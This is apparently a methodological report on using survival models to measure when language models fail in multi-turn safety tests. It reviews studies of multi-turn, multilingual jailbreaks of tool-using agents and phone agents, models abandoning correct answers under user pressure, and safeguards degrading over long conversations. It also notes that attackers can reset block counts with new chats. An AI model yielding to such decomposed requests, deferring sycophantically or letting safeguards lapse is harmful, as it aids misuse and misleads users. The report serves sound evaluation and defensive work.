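When 35 of 200 conversations fail at the same turn, Breslow's method treats them as separate failures and leaves all 35 in the comparison group each time. This is quick to compute but biases the hazard ratio toward 1. Efron's method removes the failing group gradually, subtracting 1/35 of its total weight for the second failure, 2/35 for the third and so on. An exact method computes the probability that these 35 conversations failed, out of all possible sets of 35 from the 200. There are about 10³⁹ such sets, but software can sum over them with a recursive formula.

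The complementary log-log model avoids the problem. It is a regression on the row-per-turn table, like the logistic model, with a different left-hand side:

log[−log(1 − h(t))] = αₜ + βx

This equation follows from a continuous-time model with a constant hazard ratio if the analyst sees only the turn in which each failure happened. The methods give these results for the invented test:

| Method | Quantity | Estimate |
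|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Odds ratio | 3.0 |
| Cox, exact method | Odds ratio | 3.0 |
| Complementary log-log | Hazard ratio | 2.8 |
| Cox, Efron | Hazard ratio | 2.8 |
| Cox, Breslow | Hazard ratio | 2.6 |

The first two do not contradict the next two, because an odds ratio is further from 1 than the corresponding hazard ratio. The gap closes when hazards are small. *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification*, a paper on dementia studies, notes that exp(β) from the complementary log-log model approximates the Cox hazard ratio in that case. (Some programs also use the word "exact" for another method, which averages over all possible orders of the tied failures and estimates the hazard ratio.)

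*Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data* prefers the complementary log-log model when events can happen at any moment within an interval, as human reactions do. A language model can break its policy only when it replies, so the logistic model describes a turn more naturally. But the complementary log-log model has a practical advantage when studies measure time in different units. If we merge the three turns of the invented test into one period, the odds ratio rises from 3.0 to 3.4, while the hazard ratio stays at 2.8.

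### Does the effect stay the same?

The Cox model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn. The two models from the first section, one of which fails only at turn 1 and the other at a steady rate, violate this assumption badly. The true ratio of their hazards is about 6.5 at the first turn and zero afterwards, but a Cox model would estimate a single ratio only a little above 1.

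A common check for proportional hazards uses Schoenfeld residuals. For each failure, the residual is the covariate of the conversation that failed minus its expected value under the model. In the example with five conversations and a hazard ratio of 2, the expected value of x is 4/7, or 0.57. The residual is +0.43 if a conversation with the claim fails and −0.57 if one without it does. When hazards are proportional, the residuals average zero at every turn. If they are mostly positive early and negative late, the feature has a larger effect early in the conversation than the model's constant hazard ratio implies.

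Li and colleagues ran this test on groups of covariates. In their larger model, the terms that let the effect of topic drift vary by language model clearly violated the assumption (p = 0.003), while the test found no significant violation for message length (p = 0.19). One measure of drift had p = 0.021, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six groups tested. A high p-value does not establish that an effect is constant, because a small study can miss a large change. The test can also give a low p-value when the effect within each conversation is constant but the riskiest conversations drop out early, as in Hernán's argument about hazard ratios.

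The usual remedy is to let the effect depend on the turn, for example by replacing β with β₀ + β₁(t − 1). This adds one column to the row-per-turn table. With β₀ = log 3 and β₁ = −0.2, the odds ratio falls from 3.0 at turn 1 to 1.35 at turn 5. The analyst can also estimate a separate effect for each period, such as turns 1 to 3 and turns 4 to 8, which is easier to explain but requires choosing where to divide the turns. If the feature is included only as an adjustment, the analyst can stratify by it instead of estimating its effect.

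### Models that stretch time

Accelerated failure time models describe the time of the failure directly:

log T = μ + σε

The covariates shift μ, and σ scales the random variation ε, whose distribution the analyst chooses. A feature that lowers μ by log 2 halves the time it takes to lose any given share of conversations, so a group that would have lost half its conversations by turn 8 loses half by turn 4. This effect is often easier to explain than a hazard ratio because it is expressed in turns.

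One common choice is the Weibull distribution, with the survival function

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)ᵏ], where λ = exp(μ) and k = 1/σ

In a Weibull model, the hazard rises over time if the shape parameter k is above 1, falls if it is below 1 and is constant if it equals 1. The model has proportional hazards because multiplying all survival times by a factor a multiplies the hazard by a⁻ᵏ at every time. Some other distributions, such as the log-normal, allow a hazard that first rises and then falls, but with these, rescaling the survival times no longer multiplies the hazard by a constant.

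The choice of hazard shape matters most when forecasting beyond the last turn tested. Suppose 80% of conversations have not failed after eight turns. Under a Weibull model with shape k, the median time to failure is 14 turns if k = 2, 25 if k = 1 and 77 if k = 0.5. Eight turns of data give some information about k, but usually not enough to choose between these forecasts. These models also assume that every conversation would eventually fail, which may be false for a harmless request.

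### Survival forests

A random survival forest assumes neither a constant hazard ratio nor a particular distribution. It grows many decision trees, each on a random sample of the conversations. At every branch, the algorithm considers a random subset of the features and picks the split that best separates the survival curves, usually by the log-rank statistic. Each final group gets an estimate of the cumulative hazard, and the forest averages these estimates over all trees. The forest can capture interactions, such as long messages raising the hazard only for one model and only on legal questions, but it provides no single number for the effect of a feature.

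Suresh and colleagues point out that any method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, including ordinary forests and neural networks, can also be used on the row-per-turn table. On their medical data, survival forests did better than the Cox model and some of the yes-or-no methods did better still, though the ranking depended on the data set.

### Scoring the predictions

The concordance index is one of two common measures for comparing such models on conversations that were not used to fit them. It measures how well a model ranks conversations by risk, as the share of usable pairs in which the conversation that failed first had the higher predicted risk. Tied predictions count as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

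Consider four invented conversations:

| Conversation | Outcome | Predicted risk by turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fails at turn 2 | 60% |
| B | Fails at turn 5 | 30% |
| C | Censored after turn 3 | 50% |
| D | Censored after turn 8 | 40% |

A failed first, so all three of its pairs are usable. B failed at turn 5, when D had not yet failed, so that pair is usable too. B and C cannot be compared because nobody knows whether C would have failed before turn 5, and C and D cannot be compared either. The model ranks three of the four usable pairs correctly and reverses B and D, so its concordance index is 0.75.

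Halving every predicted risk would leave this index unchanged, so it cannot show whether a forecast of 60% is accurate. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference, at a given turn, between the predicted survival probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the conversation has not failed by then and 0 if it has. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% for every conversation gives a score of 0.25.

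At turn 4, the status of C is unknown, so it gets no weight. B, C and D had all finished turn 3 without a failure, and B and D now stand in for all three with a weight of 1.5 each. The score is

(0.4² + 1.5 × 0.3² + 1.5 × 0.4²) / 4 = 0.13

This weighting by the probability of remaining corrects for early departures and relies on the same assumption. Averaging the score over all turns gives the integrated Brier score.

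Li and colleagues' results show why both measures are needed. Their basic Cox and Weibull models have nearly the same concordance index, 0.861 and 0.874, but integrated Brier scores of 0.344 and 0.180. The Cox model is good at ranking conversations but worse than a constant 50% at predicting their survival. Li and colleagues attribute its poor Brier score to overconfident survival estimates and to effects that change over time. That explanation seems incomplete, because a Cox model can fit any average survival curve through its baseline. An error in calculating the predictions could also produce such a score.

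### Illicit help from agents in seven languages

*Helpful to a Fault*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most developed use of a Cox model in a safety study so far. It tests whether agents with tools help with harmful tasks when a user spreads each task over several messages, and whether the language of the conversation affects whether they help. The tasks come from AgentHarm, a collection of harmful requests for agents.

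In the test, one language model plans a strategy that divides the task into phases, and a second plays the user for up to ten turns. Two judges check each reply, one for refusals and one for whether the agent has completed the current phase. The event is the first strategy in which the agent completes every phase. Testing stops when the event occurs, and the run is censored if it hasn't occurred after ten strategies.

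Three agents faced all 176 prompts in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu, which makes 1,232 runs per agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 took the test in English only. The Cox model is stratified by harmful intent, with English as the reference. If each of the 44 underlying tasks is one intent, a stratum contains 28 runs per agent: four versions of the prompt in seven languages. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the hazard ratios:

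| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

The paper publishes no point estimates, but if the intervals are symmetric on the log scale, as they usually are, each estimate is approximately the geometric mean of its interval's ends. Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1. Two differences remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 18 comparisons. The hazard for Qwen is about 0.57 times as high in Telugu as in English, and the hazard for Gemini is about 1.57 times as high in Urdu as in English. Because these differences are in opposite directions, they support the paper's conclusion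 that less widely used languages do not consistently make agents easier to misuse. Earlier studies had found that such languages did make chatbots easier to misuse. The intervals for GPT-5.1 are too wide to rule out an increase in the hazard of a third or more in any language.

Qwen's hazard is lower in Telugu at least partly because the agent is less skilled in that language, so the result does not show that it refuses more often. Its AgentHarm score, which measures whether the agent used the right tools in the right way, was 74.1% in Telugu and 72.6% in English. According to the paper, the agent often called the appropriate tools but failed to produce what the user wanted, so the run did not count as a jailbreak.

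Judge errors matter here only if they differ between languages. Human reviewers checked the judges in Urdu and Telugu. In a sample of 56, the completion judge was right every time it reported a success and found 97% of the real successes. The refusal judge found only 71% of refusals, but the missed refusals should rarely create false events, since the completion judge must still confirm each phase. The paper reports no such check in English, the reference language for every hazard ratio.

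The hazard ratios suggest larger differences between languages than the final success rates do. Against Qwen, 85.2% of prompts succeeded in English within ten strategies. If a hazard ratio of 0.57 applied equally to every prompt, about 66% would succeed in Telugu, but 80.1% did. One likely reason is that some tasks succeed almost at once in every language and others never do, so language affects only the tasks in between. Another is that Telugu may delay successes without preventing them, which would violate proportional hazards. The paper reports no test of that assumption and no method for handling ties, although there are only ten possible event times. If it used Breslow's method, the true ratios are probably somewhat further from 1 than the reported ones.

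An attacker who can choose the language succeeds on more prompts. At least one of the seven languages worked for 98.9% of prompts against Qwen, 81.8% against Gemini and 77.3% against GPT-5.1. But using seven languages also allows up to 70 strategies instead of ten, so part of the gain may come from extra attempts.

AgentHarm scores in English were also higher in the multi-turn test than with a single message. They rose from 16.0% to 32.3% for Claude and from 31.2% to 61.8% for DeepSeek, but only from 45.9% to 50.9% for Gemini. Here too, the comparison is between one attempt and up to a hundred turns. Instructing Qwen to refuse when the conversation reveals a harmful plan reduced its score on harmful tasks by 37% on average across the languages, and its score on harmless tasks by about 6%. A filter that checked the user's messages cut the score on harmful tasks by less than 4% in every language.

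### What a strategy measures as a clock

The paper sums the cumulative risks and calls the result restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Qwen is the easiest to misuse by this measure, followed by DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-5.1 and Claude. The AgentHarm score gives the same order. The jailbreak success rate against Claude was about 29%, so Claude's value on this measure must lie between 0.29, if every success came with the tenth strategy, and 2.9, if every one came with the first.

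That value depends on the order of the strategies, which has nothing to do with the agent. If exactly one of ten strategies works on a task, moving it from last place to first raises the task's contribution tenfold. If a planner puts its best strategies first, the hazard will start high and then fall. The fall could reflect weaker strategies, the loss of the easy tasks, or both. Testers could separate these explanations by randomizing the order or by running all ten strategies even after a success.

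The comparison between languages is better protected, because the planner wrote the strategies in English and the simulated user carried them out in every language. When the planner wrote them in French, Hindi or Telugu, AgentHarm scores for the two agents tested changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The planner's quality had a much larger effect. Replacing it and the other components with weaker models reduced Qwen's average score from 69.7% to 58.8%, while weakening only the simulated user and the judges made little difference. A hazard "per strategy" therefore depends on both the agent and the planner.

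The hazard here is per strategy, not per turn. Each strategy begins with an empty history, so results for the tenth strategy don't show how an agent behaves after nine unsuccessful attempts in the same conversation. A strategy can last from a few turns to ten. If every strategy lasted ten turns, a 30% hazard per strategy would correspond to about 3.5% per turn, assuming a constant risk. To study the effect of a long conversation, the researchers would need to record the turn of each success and fit a second model within strategies.

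### Choosing a model

| Question | Suitable model |
|---|---|
| How does a feature change the risk at each turn? | Logistic regression on the row-per-turn table |
| How does its effect compare across studies that group turns differently? | Complementary log-log model |
| Does a condition matter when the request is the same? | Cox model stratified by request, with Efron's or an exact method for ties |
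| Does the effect grow or fade during the conversation? | Either row-per-turn model, with an interaction between feature and turn |
| How many turns sooner does the failure come? | Accelerated failure time model, or a difference in restricted means |
| Which conversations will fail, when the features interact in unknown ways? | Survival forest or another machine-learning method, scored on new requests |
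| How many real conversations will contain a violation? | Separate hazards for violations and departures, combined in the cumulative incidence function |

For most tests with a limit of ten or twenty turns, logistic regression on the row-per-turn table is a good first choice. It handles ties and changing covariates without special methods, and it gives the hazards needed to calculate cumulative risk. Choosing it over the Cox model usually sacrifices little. *Comparing multilevel and Bayesian spatial random effects survival models*, a study of cancer patients, notes that several earlier studies found comparable estimates from the two approaches. The number of violations limits either model far more than the number of rows does. A test with 10,000 rows and 12 violations can support an estimate for one feature, perhaps two.

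## Does topic drift raise the risk? A study of nine models under pressure

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman study whether changes in a user's messages affect how soon a language model gives up a correct answer. They apply Cox models, accelerated failure time models and survival forests to one large set of conversations. They report that an abrupt change sharply raises the hazard, while accumulated change lowers it. They released the paper in October 2025 and presented a revised version at the ICLR conference in 2026.

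The event is the first wrong answer, not a policy violation, but the study matters for safety because people could use the same measures of drift to predict violations.

### The MT-Consistency benchmark

The conversations follow MT-Consistency, a benchmark introduced in *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025). It has 700 multiple-choice questions, from elementary to professional level, drawn from three existing sets. If the model answers correctly, the user challenges the answer up to eight times with scripted messages. One is "Are you sure?" In others, the user insults the model, claims to be an expert or claims that most people disagree. Two messages name a particular wrong answer. In one, the user suggests it, and in the other, the user pretends that they and the model already agree on it.

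*Firm or Fickle?* tested six models in two ways, either repeating one challenge for eight rounds or using eight different challenges in random order. A model's initial accuracy did not reliably predict how long it kept its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 85% of questions correctly at first and GPT-4o 78%, but Claude first changed its answer at round 4.38 on average and GPT-4o at round 6.84. These averages depend on how one counts conversations without a change. The paper's formula counts them as round 9, which gives a restricted mean, but its text assigns them −1, which would lower the average of a model that never changed its answer.

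The benchmark also has a score that gives earlier rounds more weight. A correct answer at the first follow-up is worth 1 point, at the second 0.45, at the third 0.45², and so on. A model that gets only the first right scores 1, which is more than the 0.82 scored by a model that gets only the first wrong. The score therefore rewards early firmness so heavily that later correct answers can't make up for an early mistake.

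For the survival analysis, Li and colleagues ran the benchmark on nine models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, gpt-oss 120B, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3, Mistral Large, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After they removed conversations in which the initial answer was wrong, 36,951 turns remained.

### Three measures of drift

To measure how much the messages change, Li and colleagues convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. Let eₜ be the embedding of the user's message at round t, and cₜ₋₁ the embedding of the conversation before it. The three measures are:

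- Prompt-to-prompt drift, the change from the previous message: 1 − cos(eₜ₋₁, eₜ)
- Context-to-prompt drift, the distance from the conversation so far: 1 − cos(cₜ₋₁, eₜ)
- Cumulative drift, the sum of all prompt-to-prompt drifts up to round t

Cumulative drift is the sum of the differences between consecutive messages, not the distance from the first message, so it can never fall. If the second message differs from the first by 0.3 and the third differs from the second by 0.6, the cumulative drift at round 3 is 0.9. If the fourth message repeats the second, cumulative drift rises by another 0.6 to 1.5, even though the fourth message differs from the first by only 0.3.

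Two versions of the paper describe the context embedding differently. One averages the embeddings of the earlier messages, while the conference manuscript embeds the whole text, including the model's replies. The basic Cox model also has a frailty term in the former but not in the conference manuscript. Both versions report the same concordance index for that model, 0.861, so perhaps only the description changed.

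### The reported effects

In the Cox model, the hazard ratio for prompt-to-prompt drift is about 1.2 for Gemini, 2.3 for gpt-oss, 2.8 for Qwen, 3.2 for Llama 4 and 4.6 to 4.7 for GPT-4o. If these ratios are per unit of drift, they compare an unrelated message with an exact repetition, and most changes between challenges are probably smaller than that. For GPT-4o, a 0.3 increase in drift would then multiply the hazard by 4.6^0.3, or about 1.6.

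Context-to-prompt drift also raises the hazard, with ratios from 1.1 to 3.1. Greater cumulative drift is associated with a lower hazard (ratios from 0.2 to 0.8) and, in the accelerated failure time models, with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long.

Li and colleagues conclude that the speed of change matters more than the total distance. This is plausible because a sudden new form of pressure brings an argument the model has not yet answered. A model that has already defended its answer several times has those defences in its context and may keep defending it. The effects also go in the same direction in every model for which the paper discusses a ratio, which would be surprising if the effects were only noise.

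The two experiments in *Firm or Fickle?* provide some independent support. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when the user repeated one challenge, so that there was no prompt-to-prompt drift after the first round. It changed much more when the challenges varied, with sharp drops for Claude and Qwen. But the content of the challenges also differed, because every model in the varied conversations receives messages that name a wrong answer, while most of the repeated sequences never contain one.

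Models can also become less accurate under pressure without topic drift. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, a "Think again" prompt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy by about 10% over nine turns.

### Drift between scripted messages

The topic hardly changes in these conversations, because the user keeps disputing the answer to one question and varies only the form of the pressure. The eight messages form 28 pairs, since the drift between two messages is the same in either order. In 15 of those pairs, both messages have fixed wording, so the drift is the same in every conversation. In the other 13, at least one message has a wrong answer filled in, and the drift varies with that answer.

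Prompt-to-prompt drift therefore depends largely on which two challenges were consecutive. If a message that names a wrong answer is the hardest to resist and also differs most from the generic challenges, drift would appear to raise the hazard even if the model reacted only to the content of the latest message. The regression cannot separate these two explanations because its covariates include message length, subject, difficulty and model, but not the type of challenge.

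The type of challenge matters. *Firm or Fickle?* found that Llama's accuracy fell disproportionately when the user claimed to be an expert. In the same paper, GPT-4o averaged 64% accuracy when its instructions described the user as friendly, compared with 71% without that description. Both conditions used the same messages, so drift between messages can't account for the gap.

The survival paper also does not specify the order of the messages, which affects how to interpret its results. If every conversation used the same order, nearly all of them would have the same drift at a given round. A Cox model compares conversations at the same round, so its estimate would depend mostly on the wording of the wrong answers. A random order would provide more variation, but each drift value would still reflect a particular pair of messages.

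It is also misleading to call cumulative drift "gradual". Seven abrupt changes of 0.8 add up to 5.6, while seven gentle ones of 0.1 add up to 0.7, so if high cumulative drift protected a model, abrupt changes would protect it most. A study of gradual change would need conversations that move far from their starting point in small steps, and eight messages are too few for that.

### When survival creates the drift

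The accelerated failure time models have a more basic problem because they use one summary of drift for the whole conversation, while the Cox models use the value at each turn. If the summary stops at the first wrong answer, it has the same flaw as total conversation length, because a conversation that survives longer has more time to accumulate drift.

Epidemiologists call this immortal-time bias. Patients who collect ten prescriptions live longer on average than patients who collect one, even if the drug does nothing, because a patient has to stay alive to collect the tenth. The time before the tenth prescription is called "immortal" because nobody in the ten-prescription group can die during it.

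Suppose drift has no effect on the model and each new challenge adds 0.5 to the total drift. Conversations that fail at rounds 3, 5 and 7 then have totals of 1, 2 and 3. Survival time is 1.7 times as long when the total is 2 rather than 1, and 1.4 times as long when it is 3 rather than 2. Both factors are within the reported range of 1.4 to 2.6, even though drift has no effect in this example.

The bias can even make a harmful feature look protective. In another invented test, 500 conversations have gentle changes of 0.4 and a hazard of 10% per round, and 500 have abrupt changes of 0.6 and a hazard of 20%. The table compares two ways of dividing the conversations into low-drift and high-drift groups.

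| How drift is measured | Failures with low drift | Failures with high drift |
|---|---|---|
| Total over the whole conversation, divided at 1.5 | 416 of 416 (100%) | 285 of 584 (49%) |
| Total up to round 3, among conversations still correct when it begins | 190 of 405 (47%) | 236 of 320 (74%) |

Totaling drift over the whole conversation makes high drift appear to halve the risk of failure. A low total usually means that the conversation ended early, and every conversation that ended early failed. Measuring drift up to a fixed round and counting only failures after that round gives the correct direction of the association.

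The effect of this bias on the published factors depends on where the summary stops. The benchmark can continue after a wrong answer, and a total over all eight rounds would not grow with survival but would include messages sent after the failure. However, 36,951 is not a multiple of eight or nine, so the conversations in the analysis cannot all have the same number of turns. This is consistent with ending each conversation at its first failure, although missing data could also explain it.

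Whole-conversation totals could also inflate the concordance index. In the example where every challenge adds 0.5 and drift has no effect, ranking conversations by total drift would give an index above 0.99 if the hazard were a constant 20%. The reported 0.874 may partly reflect the information these totals contain about the outcome. A live monitor, which Li and colleagues also propose, could use only the drift accumulated so far.

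### The protective effect in the Cox model

Immortal time bias does not explain the hazard ratios below 1 in the Cox analysis, because at each round the Cox model compares conversations that have lasted equally long and had the same number of changes. But earlier failures still affect which conversations remain.

Suppose two groups each have 200 conversations, 100 with firm answers that the model never abandons and 100 with shaky ones. At round 2, an abrupt change of topic overturns 60 of the shaky answers in one group, while a gentle change overturns 20 in the other. Both groups then get the same message at round 3, which overturns 30% of the remaining shaky answers. The hazard at round 3 is 12 out of 140 remaining answers (8.6%) after the abrupt change and 24 out of 180 (13.3%) after the gentle one. The hazard ratio for past abrupt drift is therefore 0.64, even though the drift protected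 no answer, because it had already overturned more of the shaky ones.

Li and colleagues suggest adaptation as the explanation, referring to conversations that survive several shifts. They cannot tell from their data whether surviving a shift makes a model firmer or whether its answer was firm from the beginning. This is the frailty problem again, and a frailty term does not reliably solve it when each conversation can fail only once.

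The two drift ratios are also hard to interpret separately because cumulative drift includes the latest change, so a jump of one unit raises both measures by one. Suppose the ratio is 4.6 for prompt-to-prompt drift and 0.5, a value within the reported range, for cumulative drift. The jump then multiplies the hazard by 4.6 × 0.5 = 2.3 in the current round and by 0.5 in every later round.

Suppose the hazard is normally 10% per round. A jump at round 2 raises it to 23% in that round and lowers it to 5% in rounds 3 to 8, so the model has a 57% chance of getting through rounds 2 to 8 without failing, compared with 48% without the jump. If these ratios were causal, an early shock would make the model more reliable over the whole conversation. That is hard to believe, and it contradicts the paper's description of abrupt drift as catastrophic. The ratios may still help predict failures, but they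 are poor evidence of what would happen if a user changed the messages.

### A quartile that fails sooner

The paper also reports that conversations in the top quartile of cumulative drift have a median survival of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations last 7.8 rounds or more. At first sight, this suggests that drift is harmful rather than protective.

The accompanying table suggests that the groups are mislabeled. It gives a high-risk median for each survival model, from 4.1 rounds for the larger Cox model to 4.6 for the forest. If cumulative drift defined the groups, the high-drift conversations and their observed median would be the same for every survival model. The groups were probably the conversations that each survival model predicted to be high-risk. A survival curve in whole rounds also cannot directly give a median such as 4.2, so the medians are presumably predicted or interpolated.

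If the label is correct, both results could still be true. Conversations with high cumulative drift at a given round have had more abrupt changes and may fail more often overall, whereas the Cox ratio compares conversations with the same latest change. But the label would then be hard to reconcile with whole-conversation totals, because the conversations with the largest totals would mostly be the longest ones.

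### A perfect score at round 8

Li and colleagues rely mainly on the accelerated failure time models for their quantitative conclusions, partly because these models have much better integrated Brier scores than the Cox models. The scores by round show where the advantage comes from:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 8 | Average over 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Cox | 0.123 | 0.366 | 0.432 | 0.446 | 0.344 |
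| Weibull | 0.123 | 0.267 | 0.195 | 0.027 | 0.180 |
| Log-normal | 0.122 | 0.265 | 0.209 | 0.000 | 0.180 |
| Survival forest | 0.122 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.084 | 0.190 |

The models are almost equal at round 1. About 88% of the log-normal model's total advantage over the basic Cox model comes from rounds 5 to 8, and its score at round 8 is a perfect 0.000.

That score is very hard to believe. Of the 140 test conversations, 52 never failed, so forecasting the survival rate of 37% for every conversation would give a Brier score of 0.23. To reach 0.000 after rounding, the model would have to be almost certain, and correct, about nearly every conversation. A single forecast of 50% would raise the score to 0.002. A model with a concordance index of 0.872 does not rank conversations well enough to make such forecasts plausible.

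An error in the scoring could produce this result. Conversations that are still correct after round 8 are censored at round 8, and some ways of calculating the Brier score give them no weight at that point. That leaves only the failures, so a model that predicts failure by round 8 for every conversation gets a nearly perfect score. If this happened, the low scores in the last rounds come from forecasts that would be badly wrong for the 52 conversations without a failure. Publishing the 140 predictions would be enough to check this.

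The size of the test set, 140 conversations, is also puzzling. Li and colleagues describe it as 20% of the conversations, but 36,951 turns would make at least 4,106 conversations even if each had nine turns, and a fifth of those is 821. Since 140 is exactly a fifth of the 700 questions, the test set may contain only one conversation per question. With so few conversations, a difference between concordance indices of 0.861 and 0.874 could easily be chance. The two figures also may not measure quite the same thing, since the Cox covariates change during a conversation. *The C-index Multiverse* (2025), which compares survival models on breast cancer data, warns of pitfalls in the software for this index and calls for better reporting.

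The failed proportionality test does not explain the difference in Brier scores either. Prompt-to-prompt drift fails the test in both Cox models (p = 0.032 in the basic one), while cumulative drift passes in both (p = 0.156 and 0.089). Li and colleagues take the failures as evidence that risk accelerates during a conversation and that accelerated failure time models capture this better. But the test concerns the effect of drift, not the underlying hazard, and the Weibull model, which scores well in the table, also assumes proportional hazards. Its better score must have another cause, such as the whole-conversation totals or the scoring.

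### An experiment on drift

No one seems to have independently replicated the drift result yet. The *Firm or Fickle?* project page adds runs from January and May 2026, but its leaderboard covers accuracy and consistency, not drift. Topol studies actual jailbreaks, but he repeats each prompt word for word, so drift between prompts is always zero. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* assigns its conditions in a factorial design, the kind of experiment needed to answer this question, but drift is not one of them.

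An easy first step would be to reanalyze the existing transcripts. An analyst could measure cumulative drift up to round 3, keep only the conversations that are still correct after that round, and compare their failures in rounds 4 to 8. The regression should include the type of the current challenge and a separate baseline for each question. If high drift still goes with fewer failures, immortal time bias cannot explain the pattern, but selection during the first three rounds still could.

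To remove that selection as well, a tester has to assign the drift at random. Every conversation gets the same challenge at a chosen round. In half of them, the message just before it is a close paraphrase of that challenge, and in the other half it is a different kind of challenge. The tester can write the earlier replies in advance so that no conversation fails before the comparison. The preceding messages also have to be equally forceful in both groups, which the tester can arrange by using several pairs of challenges and swapping their roles. If the hazard at that round is 10% in one group and 15% in the other, about 680 conversations per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

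The same design can test the effect of gradual change. One group of conversations moves to a distant subject in many small steps and the other in a single jump, with the same number of turns and the same final request. For a safety study, that request should be one the model's policy forbids, and the event should be a reply that violates the policy. Even if the effect of drift on wrong answers were well established, its effect on violations would need a separate test. A model may abandon a correct answer because it defers to the user, while refusing a forbidden request may depend on quite different training.

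## Why checks on single messages miss risk that builds up

A snapshot guardrail scores one message or one exchange without the earlier conversation. Even an accurate guardrail misses some violations, and a long conversation can contain more of them. Earlier turns can also make the model more likely to break its policy, but the guardrail can't account for them because they are not in its input. Finally, a conversation can break a policy even if no single message does, and this is the only one of the three problems that strictly requires a check on the whole conversation.

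### More violations to miss

Suppose a guardrail misses 5% of violating replies. If a conversation contains 20 such replies and the misses are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, even if the model becomes no less safe during the conversation. As with a judge's false alarms, the average risk is lower if the misses cluster. If they all occur in one language, used in 5% of conversations, the average risk is 5%, but the risk is 100% for anyone who writes in that language.

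Ordinary users will rarely get 20 violating replies out of a model, but an attacker might if the guardrail only withholds each bad reply and lets the conversation continue. Ending the conversation at the first block cuts the attacker's chance of getting a violating reply through to 5%, because the first such reply either gets through or ends the conversation. But with the 1% false-alarm rate from the first section, the guardrail would also end 39.5% of safe fifty-turn conversations. If the operator ends the conversation at the third block instead, the attacker's chance rises to 14.3%, but only 1.4% of the safe conversations end early. These figures again assume independent errors.

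This rule requires a count of earlier blocks but no record of what anyone wrote. An attacker can reset the count by opening a new chat, so the operator should count blocks per account.

### Earlier turns that raise the hazard

Suppose a tester measures a model's hazard on opening messages as 1% per turn, a guardrail misses 5% of violations, and blocked conversations continue. If the hazard stays at 1%, a violation gets through in about 0.5% of ten-turn conversations. If the conversation history raises the hazard to 10% per turn, a violation gets through in about 4.9% of them, because the guardrail still misses 5% of violations but there are ten times as many.

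A check on the model's replies can still detect these violations. Detecting them from the user's messages is harder, because "go on" is the same message at turn 2, where it leads to a harmless answer, and at turn 12, where it leads to a forbidden one.

The experiments in earlier sections gave mixed evidence on whether history raises the hazard, but one developer has reported the problem in its own product. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a crisis line when the user first reveals suicidal intent, but much later in a long exchange it gives a reply that its safeguards should have prevented. This account is useful because OpenAI can see the logs, but it does not include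 a rate or a number of turns, so outsiders cannot estimate a hazard from it.

About a week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported that a model update had reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology site heise, reported that OpenAI expected 95% reliability in longer conversations. The failure rate this implies depends on whether the 95% refers to conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations go well from start to finish, one in twenty fails, but if 95% of replies are good and the errors are independent, only 36% of conversations with 20 sensitive replies go well throughout.

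OpenAI's accompanying *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that its new mental health tests use deliberately difficult cases and that their error rates do not represent average traffic. Like hazards estimated from HarmBench, these rates would overstate the risk in an ordinary chat.

### Phone agents in four-turn conversations

*Alignment Is Local* (An, Cai and colleagues, July 2026) studies agents that operate a phone by reading its screen. It compares single requests with short conversations and tests a simple safeguard in both. The researchers wrote 43 harmful cases, such as reading out another person's identity documents or switching off a security setting. Each case had four single requests, each sent in a separate conversation, and two four-turn conversations that worked towards the same goal step by step.

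The guardrail was one instruction in the agent's system prompt, telling it to refuse risky operations. A Gemini model first judged each single reply or whole conversation, and two researchers reviewed every verdict. The table below gives the failure rates. Its last column, calculated for this report, shows what four independent tries at the guarded single-request rate would give.

| Model | Single, no guardrail | Single, guardrail | Four turns, no guardrail | Four turns, guardrail | Four independent tries, guardrail |
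|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% | 37.2% | 79.1% | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% | 23.8% | 53.5% | 44.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 14.5% | 62.8% | 34.9% | 46.6% |

With the guardrail, moving from single requests to four turns raised the failure rate by 20 to 21 percentage points in all three models. This increase is not evidence that the conversation history weakened the agents, because four independent chances to fail could have raised the rate even more. The increase does not rule out such an effect either, because the early messages are probably milder than a full single request. The judge recorded the first unsafe turn in each conversation, so An and colleagues could settle part of the question by publishing the hazard at each turn.

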